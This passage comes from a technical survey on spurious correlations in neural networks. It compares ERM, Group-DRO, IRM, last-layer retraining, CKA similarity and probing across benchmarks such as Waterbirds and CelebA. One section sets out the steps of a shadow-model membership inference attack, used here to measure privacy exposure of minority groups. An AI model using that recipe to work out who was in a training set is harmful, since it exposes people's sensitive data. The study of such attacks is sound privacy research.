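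Balancing Waterbirds in this way leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, too few to train a network to recognise birds from scratch. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it probably had most of the features it needed before it was trained on Waterbirds.

MultiNLI was the exception. Group-DRO reached 78.0% on it, and the next best method reached 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is because negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, help with only a small proportion of examples. They found these words in 7% of the training pairs.

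Researchers who lack group labels can still balance the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested this with ERM and found that the effect depended on which group was small. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and this reduced worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the same procedure discards only people who aren't blond, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improved.

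Showing the rare class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, avoids discarding data but can fail when training runs long. On CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy eventually collapsed with both techniques. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples in the rare class, and note that well-tuned early stopping appears to limit it. They also found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only with suitable class balancing. Their results show how much the ERM baseline can vary, though they did not test IRM or Group-DRO.

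### IRM and Group-DRO on new domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a framework for testing models on domains they have not seen, such as cartoons after training on photographs. They compared nine methods on seven data sets, hiding each domain in turn and training on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

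They chose between settings in three ways. The first used validation images from the training domains. The second left one of the training domains out of training and measured the models' accuracy on it. The third used images from the hidden test domain, which would not normally be available.

| Validation data | ERM, all data sets | IRM, all data sets | Group-DRO, all data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Group-DRO, Colored MNIST |
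|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Left-out training domain | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures average over three test environments, and the correlation between colour and label is reversed in only one of them.

IRM outperformed ERM overall only when models were selected using validation images from the test domain, and only because of its results on Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, ERM was 1.8 points better on average. Selecting models using validation images from the training environments can hide IRM's benefit on Colored MNIST, because a model that follows colour scores higher on those images than one that uses only shape.

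These results are weaker evidence about spurious correlations than one might expect from the number of networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every data set except Colored MNIST, changing the domain alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. Group-DRO also used the domains as its groups, so a network trained with it can still rely on a shortcut that works in every domain. The DomainBed results do show that a large network, data augmentation and careful tuning make ERM hard to beat.

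### Changes in group proportions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, covering both new domains and changes in group proportions. According to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023), the WILDS comparison included only four methods on five data sets. *Change is Hard* compared 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records.

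In their main results, Yang and colleagues had no attribute labels for training or validation, so Group-DRO treated each class as a group and could not give blond men more weight than blond women. It still raised average worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 64.5%. More than half of that gain came from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. Drawing examples equally from each class did almost as well, with 74.3% on CheXpert and 64.3% on average, so class balance probably explains most of the improvement. Group-DRO did much better when it had attribute labels for training.

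The methods helped most when the data contained a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when some attribute values were rare, and not at all when the test data included attribute values absent from training.

Yang and colleagues also trained the representation and the head separately, each with ordinary or balanced data. On data sets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the head raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the representation lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. On data sets with rare attribute values, balancing helped only when applied to the representation, by 1.1 points. The experiment used resampling and reweighting instead of Group-DRO, but it suggests that with a spurious correlation, most of the available gain comes from how the head is trained.

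Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of their positive predictions were correct. In medicine, a model that misses fewer cases of disease in the worst group may also raise more false alarms.

### Choosing which model to keep

Group labels help with choosing between trained models as well as with training them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy over four data sets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM reached 73.5% when they used group labels only for validation. A developer who can label only a small part of the data may therefore do better by labeling the validation set and training with ERM.

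Class labels can partly replace group labels in model selection. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average only 1.8 points lower than when they selected by worst-group accuracy itself, though the gap was 5.0 points on CelebA. When they selected by overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points.

When there are many groups, accuracy on the single worst group is a noisy measure for choosing a model. Experiments in *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image data sets with biases added by style transfer, suggest averaging accuracy over the three worst groups instead. This usually selected a better model when the data were diverse, but not on images of dogs.

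### Label noise

Wrong training labels are one reason to expect IRM to have an advantage. Grunenwald and colleagues found that flipping labels made ERM rely more on an inserted word, and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) explains how this can happen in a large model.

If a shortcut agrees with the true label in 90% of 1,000 examples and the labels are clean, a model that uses only the shortcut has to memorise 100 exceptions, while a model that uses the core feature has to memorise none. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the two models have to memorise about 300 and 250 exceptions, so the shortcut's disadvantage falls from 100 examples to 50.

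Qiao and Low prove a general version for linear classifiers with many more inputs than examples. With high probability, the solution based on the spurious feature has smaller weights overall if

‖w_core‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)·C

The left side measures how much larger the weights on the core feature must be than those on the spurious feature. On the right, n is the number of examples, γ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the true label, η is the fraction of flipped labels, and C is the penalty for memorising one example. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so more label noise makes it more likely to find a solution that relies on the spurious feature.

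IRMv1 discourages memorisation. To fit a mislabelled example, a network must give a confident wrong answer, which requires a large logit. For a single example, the IRMv1 gradient is the ERM gradient times a factor that turns negative when the logit is large enough, so training pushes the logit back down. Group-DRO has no such mechanism, but concentrating on the worst group slows memorisation for a while. On Colored MNIST with 25% of labels flipped, IRM still resisted memorisation after 20,000 training steps, but ERM and Group-DRO did not.

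This advantage did not appear in tests on photographs that used a pretrained network. Qiao and Low gave every method the four groups of Waterbirds or CelebA as environments and flipped 10% of the training labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.4% for ERM, 61.9% for Group-DRO and 58.8% for IRM. On CelebA, the figures were 63.1%, 63.0% and 59.3%, respectively. This setup suits IRM poorly because all the images in an environment have the same label, and Wang and Veitch had shown that IRM can fail when label proportions vary across environments.

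Qiao and Low also tried two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other, and again found that no method was consistently best. The strength of the correlation differed by less than two percentage points between these environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so IRM had little variation to use. They suggest that pretraining also helps ERM, since the network needs fewer training steps and so has less chance to memorise.

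### Repairing a biased network with few images

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested Group-DRO under much harder conditions. They first trained networks from random weights with ERM, then applied Group-DRO to the biased networks. Most of their data sets had 800 training images, including eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, including two in each.

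They compared it with last-layer retraining (DFR), which keeps the representation and refits the head on balanced data. The balanced data came from the images used for training, which probably made DFR less effective. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when the group labels were correct.

| Task and shortcut | Minority groups | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
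| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 2 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Same | 1 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling, opacity of a watermark | 2 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Same | 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair, gender | 2 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Same | 1 | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Cancer in tissue, colour cast from the hospital | 2 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Same | 1 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
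| Maturity of ovarian follicles, follicle size | 2 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group-DRO improved worst-group accuracy in eight of nine cases, but accuracy stayed below 60% in seven. Delzer and Bender suggest two reasons. The ERM networks had often fitted the training images perfectly, so Group-DRO started with almost no loss to reduce, and eight images may not represent a minority group well. Both methods did better on the follicles, where the smallest training group had 93 images and the original network had not fitted them all.

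The watermark task with two minority groups shows how unreliable model selection can be with so few images. Group-DRO scored 4.8% on it with correct group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automated tool, even though only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one minority group belonged in it. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right about 40% of such faces has a 16% chance of getting both right, so a poor model can look perfect. These results show the risk of repairing a trained network with very little data, but they don't test Group-DRO as people normally use it.

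### Why the results disagree

The next table compares worst-group accuracy on the original labels of Waterbirds and CelebA. All of these studies used pretrained networks.

| Study and use of group labels | ERM, Waterbirds | Group-DRO, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | Group-DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
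| Yang and colleagues, no group labels | 69.1% | 73.1% | 57.6% | 68.3% |
| Qiao and Low, groups given to every method | 86.7% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

ERM's accuracy varies more between studies than Group-DRO's does across the three studies that gave Group-DRO group labels. Qiao and Low trained ERM on the sum of the four groups' average losses, which already weights the groups equally. Idrissi and colleagues trained ERM without group labels, but they used the labels to choose the best model and searched widely over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties. Group-DRO's results also depend on the hyperparameter search. Qiao and Low note that their Group-DRO results were well below the original ones and that they may have tried too few settings.

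Tuning doesn't explain every gain. On MultiNLI, Group-DRO beat ERM by about 10 points in Sagawa and colleagues' and Idrissi and colleagues' studies, and by 7 points in the earlier comparison by Zhou, Ma and colleagues. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a larger difference on the Adult census data when the distribution of education changed between training and test. Group-DRO reached 56% on the worst group, compared with 8% for ERM.

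Pretraining can narrow the difference by giving the model better initial features. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently when they pretrained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet data. A strong ERM result on Waterbirds may therefore reflect the pretrained features as much as the training objective.

Robust methods may also be less reliable than their results on the standard test sets suggest. When Jo and colleagues changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, most of the methods they tested lost much of their worst-group accuracy. After a similar change to CelebA, one method that did very well on the original test set lost about 35%.

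## Comparing the features learned with and without robust training

Worst-group accuracy depends on both the representation and the head, so a better score doesn't show which one improved. Researchers can separate them by freezing the representation and fitting a new head on balanced data. When they do this, they usually find that ERM and Group-DRO networks represent the core features about equally well.

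### How last-layer retraining works

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining as a cheap way to repair a biased model, and Izmailov and colleagues then used it to measure the quality of features. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the head and freeze all the other layers.
3. Take held-out examples, with the same number from each group, and compute their representations.
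4. Fit a new linear head that predicts the label from these representations, using logistic regression.

For Waterbirds, the held-out images come from the validation set. Its smallest groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set has 532. A new head could easily overfit because the representation has 2,048 entries, far more than the number of images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful entries to zero, and average the heads they fit to ten random balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

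Training all the layers from scratch on balanced validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. The new head must therefore rely on features that the network already had.

The earlier two-feature example shows what the procedure measures. The table gives accuracy on examples where S contradicts the label, for three possible hidden layers.

| Hidden layer contains | ERM head | Retrained head |
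|---|---|---|
| C and S | 0% | 75% |
| C only | 75% | 75% |
| S only | 0% | 50% (chance) |

In balanced data, the spurious feature S carries no information about the label, so the new head gives it no weight, and the head's accuracy depends only on whether the core feature C is available. The first two hidden layers therefore get the same score after retraining. A high score is evidence that C is present, but it can't show whether S is absent.

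*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides the effects of a shortcut in a similar way. The layers before the head may encode the spurious feature or forget the core one, and the head may overweight the spurious feature or underweight the core one. Last-layer retraining corrects both problems in the head, so any remaining loss of accuracy indicates that the earlier layers have forgotten core features. This loss does not measure whether those layers encode the spurious feature.

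### Networks that rely on the background still recognise birds

The Waterbirds network described earlier did much better when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with grey. They repeated this test on networks trained with other strengths of correlation between bird and background. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Share of training birds on the matching background | Original test images | Grey backgrounds |
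|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Trained on grey backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the background alone predicted every training label. It still learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as the network trained on images without backgrounds. The same happened when the background was the label. In that experiment, worst-group accuracy after training with a perfect correlation was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without a bird.

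The logit for a whole image was also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Changing the head's weights can therefore reduce one contribution without affecting the other, as in the two-feature example.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned many of the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on Dominoes, a dataset in which each image shows one picture above another. The upper picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise and is the spurious feature. The lower picture determines the label and is harder to recognise. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

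When the upper picture matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% on the worst group. A new head still recovered the lower picture with high accuracy in the digit and clothing versions, but not in the vehicle version.

Features learned from the upper pictures can explain some of this success. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the upper pictures alone and then fitted a new head to classify the lower ones. It reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, only the digit version clearly beat its control, at about 99%. All three versions did so at correlations of 95% and 99%. A few counterexamples in the training data were therefore enough for ERM to learn the core feature, but a perfect shortcut could keep it from learning a difficult core feature.

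In a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, the representation of shape got worse as the shortcut became stronger.

| Correlation between colour and label | ERM, worst group | After retraining the head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. At a correlation of 95%, the head therefore accounts for nearly all of ERM's shortfall. At a correlation of 100%, about 17 points of the shortfall remain after retraining the head.

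### ERM and Group-DRO with new heads

If Group-DRO learns better core features than ERM, it should still outperform ERM after each network's head is replaced. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training both new heads on the same balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with early stopping for Group-DRO.

| Data | ERM, original head | Group-DRO, original head | ERM, new head | Group-DRO, new head |
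|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

Group-DRO's 22-point lead on Waterbirds disappeared, and its lead on CelebA shrank from 47 points to 2. New heads improved the best Group-DRO networks only on the satellite images, where the validation images were also closer in date to the test images than the training images were. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group-DRO succeeds mostly by learning a better head.

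The features learned with and without robust training may still differ slightly. On MultiNLI, where Group-DRO's advantage over simpler methods had been the most consistent, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% worst-group accuracy by retraining an ERM network's head, three points below the original Group-DRO result. Izmailov and colleagues also acknowledge that logistic regression may not find the best possible head.

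Without early stopping, Group-DRO training damaged the network's head more than its features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% at the best checkpoint to 68.5% at the end of training, which is no better than ERM. With new heads, the same two checkpoints scored 90.0% and 88.2%. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 66.3% with the original head, but the checkpoints scored 91.1% and 90.4% with new heads.

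ERM's features were close to their best after five passes through the data, and further training neither improved nor harmed them. Group-DRO's features on Waterbirds got somewhat worse over time, though much less than its predictions did.

Penalties on large weights had a similar effect. Among the ERM networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on CelebA, those without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads but the highest with new heads. This suggests that the strong regularisation in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments also helped largely by changing the head.

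### Features from pretraining

On Waterbirds, ERM and Group-DRO may learn similar features because pretraining on ImageNet already provides most of the features they need. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new head on the balanced validation images, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new head, accuracy rose to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, accuracy was 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

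When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, even a new head reached only 53.9%. The training set was too small to teach the network good bird features.

The comparison is more informative where training changes the features more. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% with ImageNet features alone and 88.3% after training on the faces. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues got 37.4% from a pretrained language model and 73.8% after training. Guessing among the three labels would be expected to give 33%. ERM and Group-DRO could therefore have learned different features on these data sets, but their scores were nearly equal.

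The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice between ERM and Group-DRO. With a stronger pretrained network, ERM with a new head reached 97.2% on Waterbirds. Across many networks, those with higher average accuracy before retraining tended to have higher worst-group accuracy afterwards.

### IRM and features that ERM has already learned

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives a theoretical analysis of IRM, which Izmailov and colleagues did not test. It tracks how strongly a network's weights align with an invariant feature and a spurious one, and proves that ERM learns both. If training starts with a heavy IRMv1 penalty, the network learns neither. After enough ERM pretraining, IRMv1 strengthens the invariant feature and suppresses the spurious one.

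In this model, IRMv1 affects the features themselves as well as their use, a broader effect than the Group-DRO results show. But it builds on features ERM has already learned instead of discovering new ones, and it can hold a feature back but does not erase it. The analysis also explains why IRM's results depend so much on the length of ERM pretraining.

*Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) provides related evidence from artificial graphs, in which one part of the graph determines the label and another part is only correlated with it. It reports that a frozen ERM network, given a new two-layer head trained on data without the spurious correlation, did better than many methods designed to learn invariant features. The other methods had no such help, so the result is better evidence about ERM's features than about theirs.

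Retraining helped less in the same experiment when the representation was trained without labels, by maximising a measure of the information it carried about the graph. A new head on this representation did much worse than one on ERM's, which suggests that it contained mostly spurious features. A learned representation therefore may not contain good core features, and last-layer retraining can show when they are missing.

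### Where a new head is not enough

Image networks often recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. It classified them by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new head on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%, so most of the possible change here required different features.

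*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. In the training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images did. The researchers pasted patches into malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

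| Group | ERM | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new head improved accuracy on the worst group by 21 points but misclassified many more benign lesions that had no patch. Part of this change may have little to do with patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, so ERM would tend to favour "benign", and a head fitted to balanced data would favour it less. Adding a patch to malignant images hardly affected ERM's accuracy on them, which also suggests that the patch was not the main reason for its errors on those images.

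The new head's predictions still seem to depend on the patch, because accuracy was higher with a patch than without one, by 18 points for benign images and 13 points for malignant ones. A general association between patches and benign lesions would raise accuracy on benign images with a patch but lower it on malignant ones. The head may have learned to distinguish real patches from pasted ones, though Le and colleagues did not test this.

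To check whether predictions still depended on the patch, they mapped which parts of an image contributed to the prediction. In some images, the new head had shifted emphasis from the patch to the lesion. In others, the patch still contributed, though less than the lesion. They then examined individual entries of the representation and found some that responded only to lesions and others that responded mainly to patches or image borders. A third type responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

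A linear head can give such a mixed entry any weight, but it can't separate the two signals in it. It can cancel the patch signal only if other entries carry enough information about that signal. On average, retraining set 96% of the weights to zero for the skin images, compared with 65% for Waterbirds, but some mixed entries kept a large weight.

The maps are limited evidence because Le and colleagues show only a few examples and do not measure how common each type of entry is. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not apply to other data sets. They also leave open whether logistic regression chose the wrong entries or ERM had failed to learn good enough core features.

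Some of the mixing may happen just before the head. Many image networks average each feature over all positions in the image, which combines information from the lesion and the patch. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with a learned weighting of the positions, so that the model can emphasise the object before the signals mix. This method improves on ordinary last-layer retraining, which suggests that a final representation can obscure core information that an earlier layer keeps separate.

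### Why retraining the head works

Other researchers had reported that last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. If so, fitting the head separately might itself help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the reported improvement in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

They first suspected neural collapse, in which long training pulls the representations of a class's training examples towards their average. The majority group would dominate this average and bias the original head. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new head trained on them might find a better boundary. But on all four benchmarks, the collapse was far from complete, even after more than three times the usual training.

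Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the training data and the held-out data, with the total amount of data fixed. Retraining the head gave a significant gain only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. If they were less balanced, worst-group accuracy fell. The new head's accuracy was close to that of an ERM network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the held-out set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the correlation between the two accuracies averaged more than 0.9.

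The earlier gains from retraining on supposedly unbalanced data had come from hidden balancing. In Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images came from the validation set, where the group sizes are more even. Another method gave extra weight to examples that the ERM model got wrong, which tend to come from minority groups. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the original balance and no such corrections, retraining did not improve on ERM.

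Retraining therefore tests core features only when the retraining data are balanced. Fitting a head on the original training data would test something different, which the next section discusses. The explanation also assumes that ERM has learned the core features. Hill and colleagues point out that there is still no substantial theory of why ERM learns them in large networks when a shortcut predicts most of the labels.

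### How similar the representations are

Last-layer retraining compares representations only by how well they predict the label. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, compared them directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. It compares these relations between images because the individual entries of two networks' representations don't correspond to each other.

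Let K₁ and K₂ be tables of the dot products between every pair of images' vectors in the two networks, and let H be the matrix that subtracts the averages. CKA is

CKA = tr(K₁HK₂H) / √( tr(K₁HK₁H) · tr(K₂HK₂H) )

The numerator is large when the same pairs of images are similar in both networks. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change the score.

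Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with ERM and five with Group-DRO. The similarity between an ERM network and a Group-DRO network was nearly as high as between two networks trained with the same method. The similarity between networks trained on different data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, was near zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude, as Izmailov and colleagues did, that ERM and Group-DRO learn much the same features.

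CKA compares whole representations, including any spurious features, so it provides information that last-layer retraining doesn't. But it is insensitive to features that account for little of the variation. Suppose one network's hidden layer contains a core feature C and a scaled spurious feature a·S, and another's contains only C. On balanced data, their CKA is 1/√(1 + a⁴). This is 0.71 if S is as strong as C, 0.97 if S is half as strong, and 0.99995 if it is a tenth as strong. Group-DRO could therefore erase a fairly weak spurious feature and still have a representation very similar to ERM's. The high similarity makes a large reorganisation of the features unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether the representation still encodes the background.

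### Finding out who was in the training data

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query a model tries to find out whether a particular example was in its training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, since if a hospital trained a model only on patients with some disease, for example, it would reveal a diagnosis.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. It has four steps:

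1. Train many "shadow" models on random halves of the data, so that about half of them have seen the example and half have not.
2. Record how confident each shadow model is in the example's correct label.
3. Fit one bell curve to the confidences of the models that saw the example and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model, and calculate how much more likely its confidence is under the first curve than under the second.

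A high ratio suggests that the example was in the training set. The attacker chooses a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate, the share of non-members the attack wrongly identifies as members. Attack success is the share of members it correctly identifies at that false-positive rate. For an attack that guessed at random, the two shares would be equal.

The next table gives the results for the most exposed group in each data set. The false-positive rate is about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for the others. Each Waterbirds model trained on only 28 waterbirds on land, too few to measure a rate of 0.1%.

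| Data and most exposed group | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, Group-DRO | Attack success, ERM | Attack success, Group-DRO | Attack success, last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 34.3% | 78.1% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA, blond men | 42.7% | 86.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI, neutral pairs with negation | 61.8% | 73.0% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
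| CivilComments, one of 16 groups | 53.3% | 68.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Group-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points without making the minority groups any harder to identify. These groups remained much more exposed to the attack than others. The attack found 3.1% of members in the least exposed Waterbirds group, barely more than by chance, and 0.3% in the least exposed CelebA group.

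The risk from Group-DRO may be higher than the attack's results suggest, because all the shadow models were trained with ERM. An attacker who knew that the target used Group-DRO could train the shadow models with Group-DRO too and might do better.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to memorisation. They define how much a model memorises an example as the change in its chance of predicting the correct label when that example is added to the training set. They estimated this change from the distance between the two bell curves. Adding an image of a landbird on land makes little difference, because thousands of similar images support the same prediction. An image of a waterbird on land contradicts the shortcut and has few similar images, so the network is more likely to memorise it.

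On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining left memorisation scores almost unchanged, since memorisation involves many layers and retraining changes only one. Group-DRO's scores were similar to ERM's for the majority groups and higher for the minority groups. This is plausible, because Group-DRO gives more weight to the few examples in those groups.

The difference in exposure between groups also depended on the task. All regions were about equally exposed when the task was to classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. When Zhang and colleagues merged the types into four, most regions became less exposed, but the attack still identified about 6% of the training images from Africa, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The representations of the African images also changed least between the two tasks, as measured by CKA. The simpler task needed fewer features. Three directions accounted for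 95% of the variation in its representation, compared with 25 for the original task.

Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. On CelebA, stronger protection reduced the worst group's exposure but also its accuracy. On Waterbirds, where the researchers trained from random weights, stronger protection made no clear difference to exposure.

Whether a photograph was in the training set is a different kind of information from an attribute such as gender. The membership attack uses only the model's output probabilities to infer whether a particular photograph of a blond man was in the training set. An attribute test measures whether a person's gender can be predicted from the model's representation of their face, including for faces that were not in the training set.

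A network can reveal which examples it was trained on without encoding a spurious attribute, or the reverse. A network whose representation contained only hair colour, not gender, could still reveal membership by being unusually confident on its training photographs. A network trained only on ImageNet might encode gender, but it can't reveal who was in the CelebA training set because it never used that set. The attack's unchanged success therefore shows that Group-DRO doesn't make minority examples less identifiable, but it isn't evidence that the representation still contains gender or background.

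## Testing whether the spurious attribute can still be read from the features

CKA can miss a weak spurious feature, whereas a probe tests for the attribute directly. On CelebA, a linear probe predicts gender from a Group-DRO network's features almost as accurately as from an ERM network's.

### How to train and score a probe

Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and compute the representation of each example.
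2. Pair each representation with the value of the spurious attribute instead of the task label.
3. Fit a classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts the attribute from the representation.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples that were not used to fit it.

Probe accuracy means little without a baseline, the simplest of which is to always give the most common answer. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) fixes this baseline at 50% by sampling equal numbers of examples with and without the attribute. It also probes networks that have not learned the task. In one test, the attribute was whether every word of one sentence also appeared in another. Probe accuracy was 59.7% for a language model with random weights, 77.4% for the pretrained model and 88.8% after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Much of the information was therefore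 available before fine-tuning.

Core features can also raise a probe's score. In the two-feature example, C agrees with the label for 75% of examples, and S does so for 85% when the two environments are pooled. Suppose the representation contains only C. A probe can still predict S by assuming that it equals C, which is right when both features agree with the label and when both disagree with it. Because C and S are independent given the label, the probability of this is

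0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.6375 + 0.0375 = 67.5%

A score of 67.5% on these data is therefore not evidence that the representation contains S. This baseline rises as the core feature becomes more predictive of the label.

| Representation contains | Probe accuracy for S, pooled data | Probe accuracy for S, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 67.5% | 50% |
| A core feature that always matches the label | 85% | 50% |
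| C and S | 100% | 100% |
| C, and S at a hundredth of its strength | 100% | 100% |

A probe can predict S better than chance from C alone, because both are correlated with the label. Using balanced data, in which S is unrelated to the label, removes this problem. So does probing only examples with the same label. Among examples labelled +1, always guessing S = +1 is right 85% of the time, and knowing C doesn't improve on that, so a higher score would have to come from information about S itself in the features.

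The last row of the table assumes that the probe can give the faint copy of S a large enough weight. A strong penalty on the probe's weights, or too little training, could prevent this and make S seem absent.

### Probes can use core features unnecessarily

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for the spurious attribute can use the core features even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They study linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

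Suppose a representation has one entry for gender and one for hair colour, and the hair entry is always ±1. For some faces, the gender entry is ±1 and has the same sign as the hair entry. For the others, the gender entry is ±3 and has the opposite sign. A probe that uses only the gender entry classifies every face correctly by gender, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights the two entries equally does too, but with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favours it.

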